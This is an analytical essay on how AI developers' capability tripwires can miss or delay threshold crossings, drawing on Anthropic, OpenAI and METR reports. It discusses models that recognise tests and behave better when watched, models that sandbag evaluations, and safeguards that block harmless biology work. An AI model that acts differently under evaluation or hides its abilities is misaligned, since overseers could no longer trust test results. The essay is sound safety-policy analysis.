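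If Anthropic had applied its CB-1 default to CB-2, it would probably have had to treat that higher threshold as crossed too. It placed Mythos 5 "near the border" and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, which is far from compelling evidence that the model fell short. A developer may reasonably want stronger evidence for a threshold with more burdensome consequences, but it should say how much stronger before it sees the results.

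Anthropic added safeguards against novel weapons anyway. It gave Fable 5 classifiers that restrict advanced biological research, and planned to give vetted researchers access to Mythos 5's abilities in biology. It kept its existing security controls, although it thought a determined, well-resourced state might have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Declaring the line officially crossed might have put more pressure on the company to fix that weakness.

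In September, Anthropic again concluded that a new version, Mythos 5.1, had not crossed CB-2, and again chose to apply the extra safeguards. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision but asks what higher score would have changed it. Without an answer, nobody outside the company can tell whether the models are still some way below the threshold or whether the standard of proof rises with each one.

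A similar doubt arose over AI research, where Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress. By June, the company's automated tests could no longer rule out a doubling, and it relied on other evidence to conclude that none had happened. Mowshowitz objects to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. This estimate neither proves nor rules out a doubling, so the verdict depends almost entirely on which conclusion is the default.

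### Warning levels below the threshold

A threshold like CB-2 describes the end of a long process that no developer could ethically test from start to finish. A company needs evidence about nearly every step to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but it can conclude that the model hasn't by pointing to a single step where the model is weak or where nobody has tested it. This favours a verdict of "not crossed" even when everyone involved is honest.

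One proposed remedy is to keep the high thresholds and add warning levels below them. Each level is based on a measurable sign of progress past one bottleneck in the process, such as how long a team takes with the model's help or how often human experts have to correct the model. The developer commits in advance to a response at each level. If the evidence reaches a level, the developer must escalate or explain why not.

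For example, a model might reach the first level when generalists using it do as well as specialists on a harmless design task. The developer would then have to limit advanced biology to vetted users. The model might reach the second level when expert reviewers find no critical gap in at least one plan from a weapons-planning trial. The developer would then have to protect the weights against theft by states. Based on Anthropic's published results, Mythos 5 would have reached the first level but not the second. Anthropic would have been required to adopt much the same restrictions as it chose voluntarily, and everyone would have known which finding would require the next step.

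Warning levels don't eliminate undetermined results. The crop exercise was too small to show convincingly that generalists matched specialists, so the first level would need its own default for undetermined results. An error there would matter less than an error about CB-2, because the response is smaller.

The developer also has to choose the right bottlenecks. If a model makes planning ten times faster but attackers fail mainly in production, the model will reach a level based on planning time without adding much danger. Specialists would need to review the levels as they learn where real projects stall. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds rely more on judgement because they don't break the path to a critical level into measured steps.

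### The cost of acting on doubt

A cautious default can interrupt harmless work. Fable 5 passes a request to an older, less capable model when its safeguards detect a risky subject. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this happened to almost all biology questions at launch, and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company reduced these interruptions by about 85 per cent in August. If it could do that while still restricting the riskier research, most of the earlier interruptions probably prevented no harm.

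More selective filters are hard to build because useful and dangerous work overlap. A scientist developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen the vaccine is meant to stop. OpenAI accepts that Astra's safeguards can slow or block legitimate security work. Defenders use that work to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, so safeguards that are too cautious can increase the risk they are meant to reduce.

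A tripwire that goes off for every new model also gives people no information about any particular one. CB-1 has come close to this, since Anthropic has now treated many models as having reached it. This hardly matters for classifiers, which work whether or not anybody is watching, but it matters much more for an alarm that requires a decision. If OpenAI's staff investigate 50 false alarms in a row, they may spend very little of their 30 minutes on the next one.

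If every inconclusive result stopped a release, a developer would have a strong incentive to call an ambiguous score reassuring, or to choose a test that its models were sure to do badly on. A strict rule could therefore lead to fewer declared crossings than a mild one.

A developer can avoid much of this cost by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. Let *p* be the chance that a model with an undetermined result has crossed the line, *H* the harm a measure would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if *pH* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. With invented costs and a preventable harm of 100 units, the results are:

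| Measure | Cost | Worth taking if the chance of a crossing is above |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor how people use the model | 2 | 2% |
| Limit risky uses to vetted people | 15 | 15% |
| Pause all work on the model | 60 | 60% |

In the earlier example, 23 of the 43 models with undetermined results, or 53 per cent, had the capability. At that probability, the developer should monitor such a model and limit its use but needn't pause all work on it. If a better test lowers the chance that the model has the capability to 10 per cent, the developer can lift the limits and keep the monitoring. This simplified calculation assumes that each measure works alone. Once monitoring and limits are in place, a pause would prevent less harm, so the case for it is weaker than the table suggests.

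The companies have responded in roughly this way. OpenAI continued with smaller training runs while it held back the largest. Anthropic started with broad filters on Fable 5 and narrowed them within two months. It still offers a restricted version to everyone and a less restricted one to organisations it has verified (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

But if the response is mild, a developer can comfortably leave the question unsettled. It could keep the mildest measure in place for years, always promising further tests, while its models grew more dangerous. To prevent this, the policy can set a date by which the developer must either rule out the capability or move to the next measure.

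Starting with a mild response also depends on being able to strengthen it later, which a developer can't do once it has published a model's weights. An undetermined result should therefore stop the developer from publishing them, even if it would justify only monitoring and limits for a model that stays on the company's own servers.

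## Tests that miss a crossing

A tripwire's detection rate is the chance that its test registers a crossing that has occurred. It depends on the choice of tasks, the effort testers put in, and the rule for turning scores into a verdict. Any of these can greatly lower the rate without anyone making an obvious mistake.

### Twenty tasks and a pass mark of ten

Suppose a test has 20 tasks, and the tripwire goes off if a model completes at least 10. A dangerous model with a true success rate of 60 per cent completes 12 tasks on average, but its score varies by chance. If the tasks are independent, its chance of completing 10 or more is about 87 per cent. The tripwire therefore misses about one such model in eight, even when the testers make no mistakes.

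If the testers use a clumsy prompt, the same model might show a success rate of only 40 per cent. It then completes eight tasks on average, and its chance of setting off the tripwire falls to about 24 per cent. The model is just as dangerous, because anyone with a better prompt can still get a 60 per cent success rate from it.

A longer test doesn't solve this problem:

| Success rate the model shows | Chance of completing 10 or more of 20 tasks | Chance of completing 50 or more of 100 tasks |
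|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87% | 98% |
| 50% | 59% | 54% |
| 40% | 24% | 3% |

The longer test is better when elicitation is good, but it misses 97 per cent of crossings when elicitation is weak. In that case, only a lucky score can set off the tripwire, and adding tasks makes a lucky score less likely. The developer gets a more precise estimate of the model's under-elicited performance, which is lower than its actual capability.

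Lowering the pass mark works better. If the tripwire goes off at 7 tasks out of 20, a model with a 40 per cent success rate sets it off 75 per cent of the time. The lower mark also causes more false alarms. A harmless model with a 20 per cent success rate would set off the new tripwire about 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for the original. If a false alarm only means two weeks of extra testing, the better detection seems worth it.

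For some dangers, a single success is enough to cause serious harm. If a model fails all of *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 3/*n*, which comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for the success rate *p*. After 20 failures the rate could still be about 15 per cent, and after 100 failures about 3 per cent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts, each with a 3 per cent chance of success, has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

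Repeated runs of the same task provide fewer independent trials than they appear to. METR runs each model six times on every task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Six failures on one task are therefore not much more informative than one, and 20 tasks run six times each provide far fewer than 120 independent trials.

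### Conditions joined by "and"

Drafters often add requirements to a trigger condition to exclude harmless cases. OpenAI's first condition for Critical cyber capability combines roughly four: a model must produce working attacks, for flaws of every severity, in many well-defended systems, without human help.

Suppose a model meets all four requirements, and testers have an 80 per cent chance of recognising each one. If these chances are independent, the testers recognise all four only 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the tripwire misses most crossings.

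A developer could instead treat the requirements as warning signs and act on fewer than four. To compare false alarms, suppose that a model that meets none of the requirements has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to meet each one:

| The tripwire goes off if testers recognise | Crossings detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 41% | Under 0.001% |
| At least three | 82% | 0.05% |
| At least two | 97% | 1.4% |
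| Any one | 99.8% | 19% |

The "any one" rule catches almost every crossing but gives a false alarm for nearly one harmless model in five. On these numbers, "at least two" looks much better than either extreme. In practice, though, many harmless models actually meet one or two of the requirements. For instance, a model might find flaws without help but be unable to exploit them. Such models would set off the looser rules more often than the table suggests.

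The table's figures also depend on the tests failing independently. If one bad prompt affects all four tests, they succeed or fail together, so every rule detects 80 per cent of crossings and the looser rules have no advantage. Warning signs are most useful when they come from different sources, such as a test, records of the model's use, and an outside expert's attempt to break something with it.

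### Too little elicitation

Testers can underestimate a model by a large margin. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from an early cybersecurity benchmark, on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a common type of memory flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Only the second team's results would have triggered a tripwire set at 50 per cent.

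Barnett and Thiergart thought that elicitation might become easier as developers trained models to work as agents, but a model's score can still depend heavily on the test setup. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of abstract puzzles with the standard software of the foundation that runs it, and 99.9% with a setup called a Provider Adapter. Solving puzzles isn't dangerous, but a 37-point difference would matter a great deal in a test of a dangerous capability.

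METR's routine is one example of reasonable effort. Its staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose the scaffolding and fix spurious failures. They then launch about 1,000 runs on a separate set of tasks, and check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough computing budget to finish. This usually takes at least one or two weeks, and a company in a hurry to release a model may be tempted to cut it short.

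A safety framework could set a minimum level of testing effort and require the developer to report how the model's score changed as testers put in more. If the score was still rising when they stopped, the developer should treat the final score as a lower limit on the model's ability.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. A model trained on many test-like situations may be more careful in them, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on "metagaming" in evaluations and in training, meaning reasoning that goes beyond the task itself to how the task is graded or monitored.

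The problem is most serious for trigger conditions about a model's conduct. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 per cent of real cases, but recognises 80 per cent of test cases as tests and behaves perfectly in those. It then breaks the rule in only 1 per cent of test cases, so a hundred tests have a 63 per cent chance of catching it at least once. If it recognised none of the tests, the chance would be 99 per cent.

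This casts some doubt on Astra's perfect record in OpenAI's tests of whether it would attack nearby security systems. The record would be stronger evidence if OpenAI could show that the model didn't recognise the situation as a test. Tests built from real work should help, and the system card has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating how OpenAI's own staff use its coding tool, Codex.

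Sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose so that testers underestimate it, is harder to deal with. Testers can usually overcome a poor prompt with extra effort, but that may not be enough when the model is working against them. Such a model could also fail every test of an ability, so combining several tests would add little.

One remedy that Barnett and Thiergart discuss is to train the model further on examples of good performance, which may force it to show what it can do. This fails for abilities that exceed any human's, because people can't supply the examples. Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which helps only if that reasoning reflects what the model is really doing. Anthropic let METR do this for ten business days when METR assessed Mythos 5.1.

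A developer could estimate how often its testers detect hidden abilities by planting some for them to find. One team would train 20 copies of a model to hide a harmless skill, mix them with ordinary copies, and give them all to a second team that doesn't know which is which. If the second team found the skill in 12 of the 20, its detection rate would be roughly 60 per cent. The margin of error would be wide, and a model that learned to sandbag by itself might hide its abilities better than models trained to do so. Even so, a rough estimate would be more useful than assuming the tests work.

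### Saturated tests and a staff survey

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists several tests that the model has saturated. One is the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, on which the model scored 98 per cent. Two models with near-perfect scores on a test may still differ greatly in ability. If a threshold lies above the test's hardest question, the test can't show which model has crossed it.

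METR ran into this problem with three successive Anthropic models. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't establish one. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

As its tests became less informative, METR depended more on the company it was evaluating. By September, METR (2026) was assessing Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic supplied. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and METR added a few tests of its own. METR (2026) again drew on a questionnaire and an interview to assess Mythos 5.2, and was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

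Anthropic had already put a good deal of weight on the opinions of its own staff in its February 2026 risk report. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of employees who used Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

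METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. METR also criticised how Anthropic had framed the survey. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey.

Even a unanimous result would have been inconclusive. If 20 employees all say that a model can't do their job, up to about 15 per cent of similar employees might still disagree, according to the 3/*n* rule. The employees could also all be wrong, which the rule doesn't account for.

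METR found that Anthropic had considered the full automation of research but overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before then. A better survey would not have filled this gap in the argument. In November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from a later METR investigation that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for such a speed-up. Anthropic declared the threshold met a few days later.

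METR nevertheless agreed with the February report that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The lack of reports is some evidence because the model was public, so somebody would probably have noticed. But Anthropic had reached the right answer without enough evidence, and could have cleared a dangerous model by the same reasoning.

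A randomised experiment would be better evidence than a survey. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

This pilot used only one task and compared two AI models without measuring how people would do without either. But it didn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. A comparison of times is also harder to saturate than a pass mark, because a better model can keep reducing the time.

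### A halt at a two-month time horizon

One proposal for automated AI research would replace the company's judgement with a numerical threshold. Developers would halt when an independent body measured METR's 50 per cent time horizon at two months or more, which is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon as a way to express an AI model's ability in human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to the model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give its form as

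log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

*P* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*. More capable models have a higher *a*, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *P* is 50 per cent, the left side is zero, so the horizon is *t* = 2^(*a*/*b*). The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can manage, and the model usually finishes them much sooner than a person would.

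The horizon has grown very quickly. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR updated its figures on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including Astra, had reached about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

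The error ranges have grown too. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model completed so many tasks in the test suite that few were left to show its limits. METR (2026) had warned of this shortage in January, and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the suite had 31 tasks with an estimated length of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of them.

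The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, or nearly nine times the latest value. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will get there in about 11 months. But the date depends heavily on which part of the error range counts. With an interval as wide in proportion as the one for Opus 4.6, the results would be:

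| The condition is met when | Central estimate at that point | Months after November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The top of the range reaches 350 hours | About 64 hours | 2 |
| The central estimate reaches 350 hours | 350 hours | 11 |
| The bottom of the range reaches 350 hours | About 790 hours | 16 |

So the same words could require a halt in early 2027 or in spring 2028. The proposal should also specify that the two months are measured in working hours, since two months around the clock is about 1,460 hours, and that reading would delay the halt by about another seven months.

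Errors in the human times can also make the tripwire go off at the wrong time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, the tripwire would then go off about four months early or late. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally has little effect on the trend.

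*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that the ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously better. The comparison is more certain than the overlap suggests, because both models faced the same tasks and many of the errors cancel. They don't cancel when a model is compared with a fixed line at two months, because errors in the human times shift the model's measured horizon but not the line.

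METR could time people on longer tasks. It pays them $75 to $250 an hour including bonuses, so one attempt at a 350-hour task would cost about $26,000 to $88,000. With the usual four attempts per task, 20 such tasks would cost about $2 million to $7 million, which AI companies could easily afford. Finding 80 skilled people who are free for two months would be harder, and the horizon would grow by nearly half while they worked.

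A small set of tasks would also be easy to train for. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range that mattered in 2025, and their topics were public. A developer could raise its model's score by training on similar work, perhaps unintentionally, or neglect those topics to avoid a halt.

Even an accurate measurement of a model's horizon might not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a poor guide to difficulty for AI models on tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. They found that a tenfold increase in the horizon takes much less improvement in that range than elsewhere. The relationship was steadier on longer tasks, but nobody knows whether it holds between a week and two months.

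METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside two companies, at an 80 per cent success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also asked models to design evaluations its researchers could use, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model could therefore reach a two-month horizon on METR's tasks and still be a poor independent researcher.

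AI can speed up research long before it can work independently. When Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress, the best public models had a horizon of about a week, so a tripwire set at two months would not have been triggered. That may be acceptable for a tripwire that halts development, but a company would need a lower threshold to trigger stronger safeguards.

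The proposal's strengths are that an outside body can do the measuring and that the company doesn't decide what counts as "dramatic" acceleration. Two changes would make it more practical. The condition should use the top of the error range, so that a poor measurement can't postpone the halt. It should also count as met if the test suite has too few hard tasks to show that a model is below two months. Developers would then have a strong reason to pay for harder tasks before their models needed them.

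## Firing early enough to act

A tripwire can detect every threshold crossing and still fail if it goes off a month before the harm and the safeguards take six months to build. How early it must go off depends on how long people take to respond and how fast models improve in the meantime, both of which a developer can estimate.

### The timing rule

After a model crosses a trigger, somebody has to measure it, decide that the result meets the condition, and install the safeguards. The tripwire works only if

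measuring + deciding + installing < time from the trigger to the danger

The time it takes to measure a model's capabilities includes the wait for the next test. Suppose a company tests its models every 60 days, takes 21 days to run the tests and 12 to decide what the results mean, and needs 90 days to install the safeguards. If a model crosses the trigger just after a test, the safeguards won't be in place for 183 days, or about six months.

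If a capability doubles every *d* days and the delays total *L* days, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) before the safeguards are ready. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every three and a half months. With *d* at 105 and *L* at 183, the factor is about 3.3, so the company must set its trigger at no more than 30 per cent of the dangerous level. If the danger began with tasks that take a person 350 hours, the tripwire would have to go off at tasks that take about 105 hours.

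The table gives the highest workable trigger, as a share of the dangerous level, for other delays and speeds:

| Total delay | Capability doubles every 210 days | Every 105 days | Every 53 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 91% | 82% | 68% |
| 90 days | 74% | 55% | 31% |
| 183 days | 55% | 30% | 9% |

Halving the doubling time shrinks a tripwire's margin as much as doubling the delays. AI that speeds up AI research is therefore especially important, because it shortens the doubling time for other abilities too. A biology tripwire with a comfortable margin in January could have almost none by December, even if its wording stayed the same.

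The company has more control over the delays. If it builds the safeguards in advance, the delay falls from 183 days to 93, and the trigger can rise from 30 to 54 per cent of the dangerous level. But safeguards can be counted as installed only if they work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on Anthropic's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier.

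Capability rises in steps, one model at a time, but the rule is based on smooth growth. The estimated time horizon, for example, rose 2.4-fold from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. If the trigger is set at half the dangerous level, a jump of that size could take a developer from a model just below the trigger to one past the dangerous level. The developer therefore has to set the trigger low enough to allow for the largest plausible jump between tests, or test models partway through training.

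### Buffers and precursor capabilities

A safety buffer is the gap a developer deliberately leaves between the trigger and the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, defined its buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The company aimed to design warning tests that would go off while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, and it promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months.

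Anthropic later estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about six months. A crossing could go unnoticed for three of those months, which leaves about three months to decide on a response and install it. If the pace of progress doubles, the sixfold increase takes only three months. The next test comes after 71 days, when effective compute has grown fourfold. That leaves the company three weeks to respond, less than a quarter of the time it had at the slower pace.

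With a wide buffer, the developer burdens models that are months away from being dangerous. The buffer is also hard to set without a scale for measuring the distance to danger. Nobody knows how far a model that answers biology questions is from one that can coach a novice through making a weapon, so "six times below" has no clear meaning there.

Testing for precursor capabilities avoids that difficulty. A precursor is a smaller ability that a model needs before it can have the dangerous one. The parts of a dangerous ability that Pistillo wants standards bodies to define are similar. The developer tests for the precursor and acts when it appears. A good precursor is easy to test for and appears well before the dangerous ability. It must also be necessary, because a model that can gain the dangerous ability without it will not set off the tripwire.

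Writing code is a precursor to automated AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. The company adds that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. It is still useful as an early warning, because the company can count code every day, long before any benchmark shows that its models are improving faster.

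It is hard to choose how large an increase in code should trigger the tripwire. Kwa (2026) argues that an eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided that the code is as good and concise as before. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree. The gain depends on how much research output depends on code and how useful each line is. If research output is proportional to code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*) and only the code increases, eight times the code doubles output when *a* is a third and multiplies it by 2.8 when *a* is a half. If each line contributes only half as much, those multipliers fall to 1.6 and 2. A tripwire based on code would therefore be best used to start a closer investigation.

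### OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI's current framework defines its Critical level for self-improvement as fully automated AI research and gives two indicators of it. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for "several months". OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement and four weeks as an example of the accelerated time.

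The lagging indicator is met very late. If "several" means six months, the company makes as much progress before meeting the condition as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace (6 × 5). In OpenAI's example, a company producing a generation every four weeks would produce six in those six months, each as large an advance as the one from o1 to o3.

Even this assumes the pace jumps from normal to fivefold overnight. If it climbs steadily over a year, it averages three times normal, and the company makes another 36 months of progress during that year. The indicator then goes off 18 months after the acceleration began, when the company has already made five and a half years' worth of progress. Reading "several" as three months instead of six still gives a total of more than four years.

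The leading indicator is meant to go off first, with the lagging one as a backstop, as OpenAI could fairly point out. But the leading indicator is a superhuman research scientist, which is itself the danger or very close to it. The framework also names no test for such a scientist. It is unclear, for example, whether a model would qualify if it designed better experiments than any human but often failed to notice that its results were wrong. OpenAI's staff would have to decide this when the answer might stop their work, since the framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

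The lagging indicator is no easier to measure. OpenAI gives one example of a generational improvement but doesn't say how to tell whether a later advance is equally large. A company could release smaller updates more often and argue that none was a generational improvement. The fixed baseline of 2024 is a strength because it stops the comparison from drifting as progress speeds up. The proposal to halt at a two-month time horizon is one attempt to replace the rest of the indicator with something outsiders can measure.

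OpenAI also has an earlier warning, its High level, which a model reaches when it helps as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". This is a reasonable precursor, but it leaves a wide gap between a company whose researchers have good assistants and one that makes five years' progress in one year. A company could progress at two or three times its normal pace for years without meeting either Critical indicator.

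### Anthropic's threshold before and after July 2026

Anthropic chose a lower number in its 2025 policy, where the higher of two thresholds for AI research was the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". This meant fitting two years of growth in effective compute, at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024, into one year. At 35-fold a year, two years of growth is roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). Projected growth counted as well as observed growth.

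Zinner describes two ways to meet the threshold in the policy that took effect in July 2026. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company meets it if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress across its models, which the policy defines as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year.

Several qualifications make the doubling stricter than it sounds. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant AI help and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so hiring more staff or buying more computers isn't enough. It must also seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

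Measuring acceleration against the fastest earlier period, rather than a recent average, delays the alarm. Suppose progress now runs at 1.9 times its average over the previous year and a half, but the fastest sustained stretch before AI helped was 20 per cent quicker than that average. Against the faster baseline, the acceleration is only about 1.6 times. Anthropic has a good reason for the stricter comparison, which prevents recovery from a slow year from being mistaken for a breakthrough.

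The pace-of-progress route covers a large speed-up before full automation, the danger that Anthropic's February report had overlooked. In its May review of that report, METR (2026) recommended that the company publish evidence that would serve as "more leading indicators". By November, Anthropic had declared the threshold met through the pace-of-progress route, even though its newest released model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers.

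### From August's "less than 2" to November

On August 14, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its products and systems. The risk report still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before because Anthropic's best task-based tests had become saturated.

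The public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had become a key reason the faster trend continued.

The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes its statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The company's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two".

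The estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2, but nobody can measure the pace of research to within two per cent, so Anthropic could have been on either side of the line. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not. If the policy's default had been to act unless Anthropic could rule out a doubling, the company would have been due to act in August on the basis of its own private report.

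Anthropic's position then changed within about two weeks, mostly in documents for investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to offer its shares to the public, was followed by two amendments:

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote about acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
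| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

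The last two entries are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But an investor who read only the system card would have got the opposite impression from one who read the filing a day later. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic admits in the first amendment that it had already missed an acceleration once, and this is the most useful admission for judging the tripwire. If it did cross the threshold in mid-July, it took 118 days to declare so. A capability that doubles every 105 days grows about 2.2-fold in that time.

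### How METR measured the pace

Checking a claim about the pace of research also takes time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR published its findings on 5 November, 85 days after it started.

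The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted a trend to the scores and compared its slope before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR found most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

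A lasting acceleration is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year and one discovery adds 5 points at once. Six months later the index has risen 10 points instead of 5, the same as if its growth rate had doubled. After a year it has risen 15 points, while a doubled rate would have produced 20. After two years it has risen 25, compared with 40 for a doubled rate. Waiting long enough to tell the two cases apart leaves less time to act.

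Epoch AI fits several rival curves to the same data, including a straight line, a line with one bend, and curves that accelerate gradually. It chooses between the straight and bent lines with a statistical criterion that penalises extra complexity. The penalty guards against mistaking random scatter for a bend, but it may also delay detection of a recent bend until several more AI models have appeared.

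*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that with only public models, a sceptic could argue that Anthropic's Mythos was a one-time jump and that the slope hadn't changed. METR's data on unreleased models made that argument much weaker and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, which is the right date for this purpose because a model can speed up research as soon as researchers have it.

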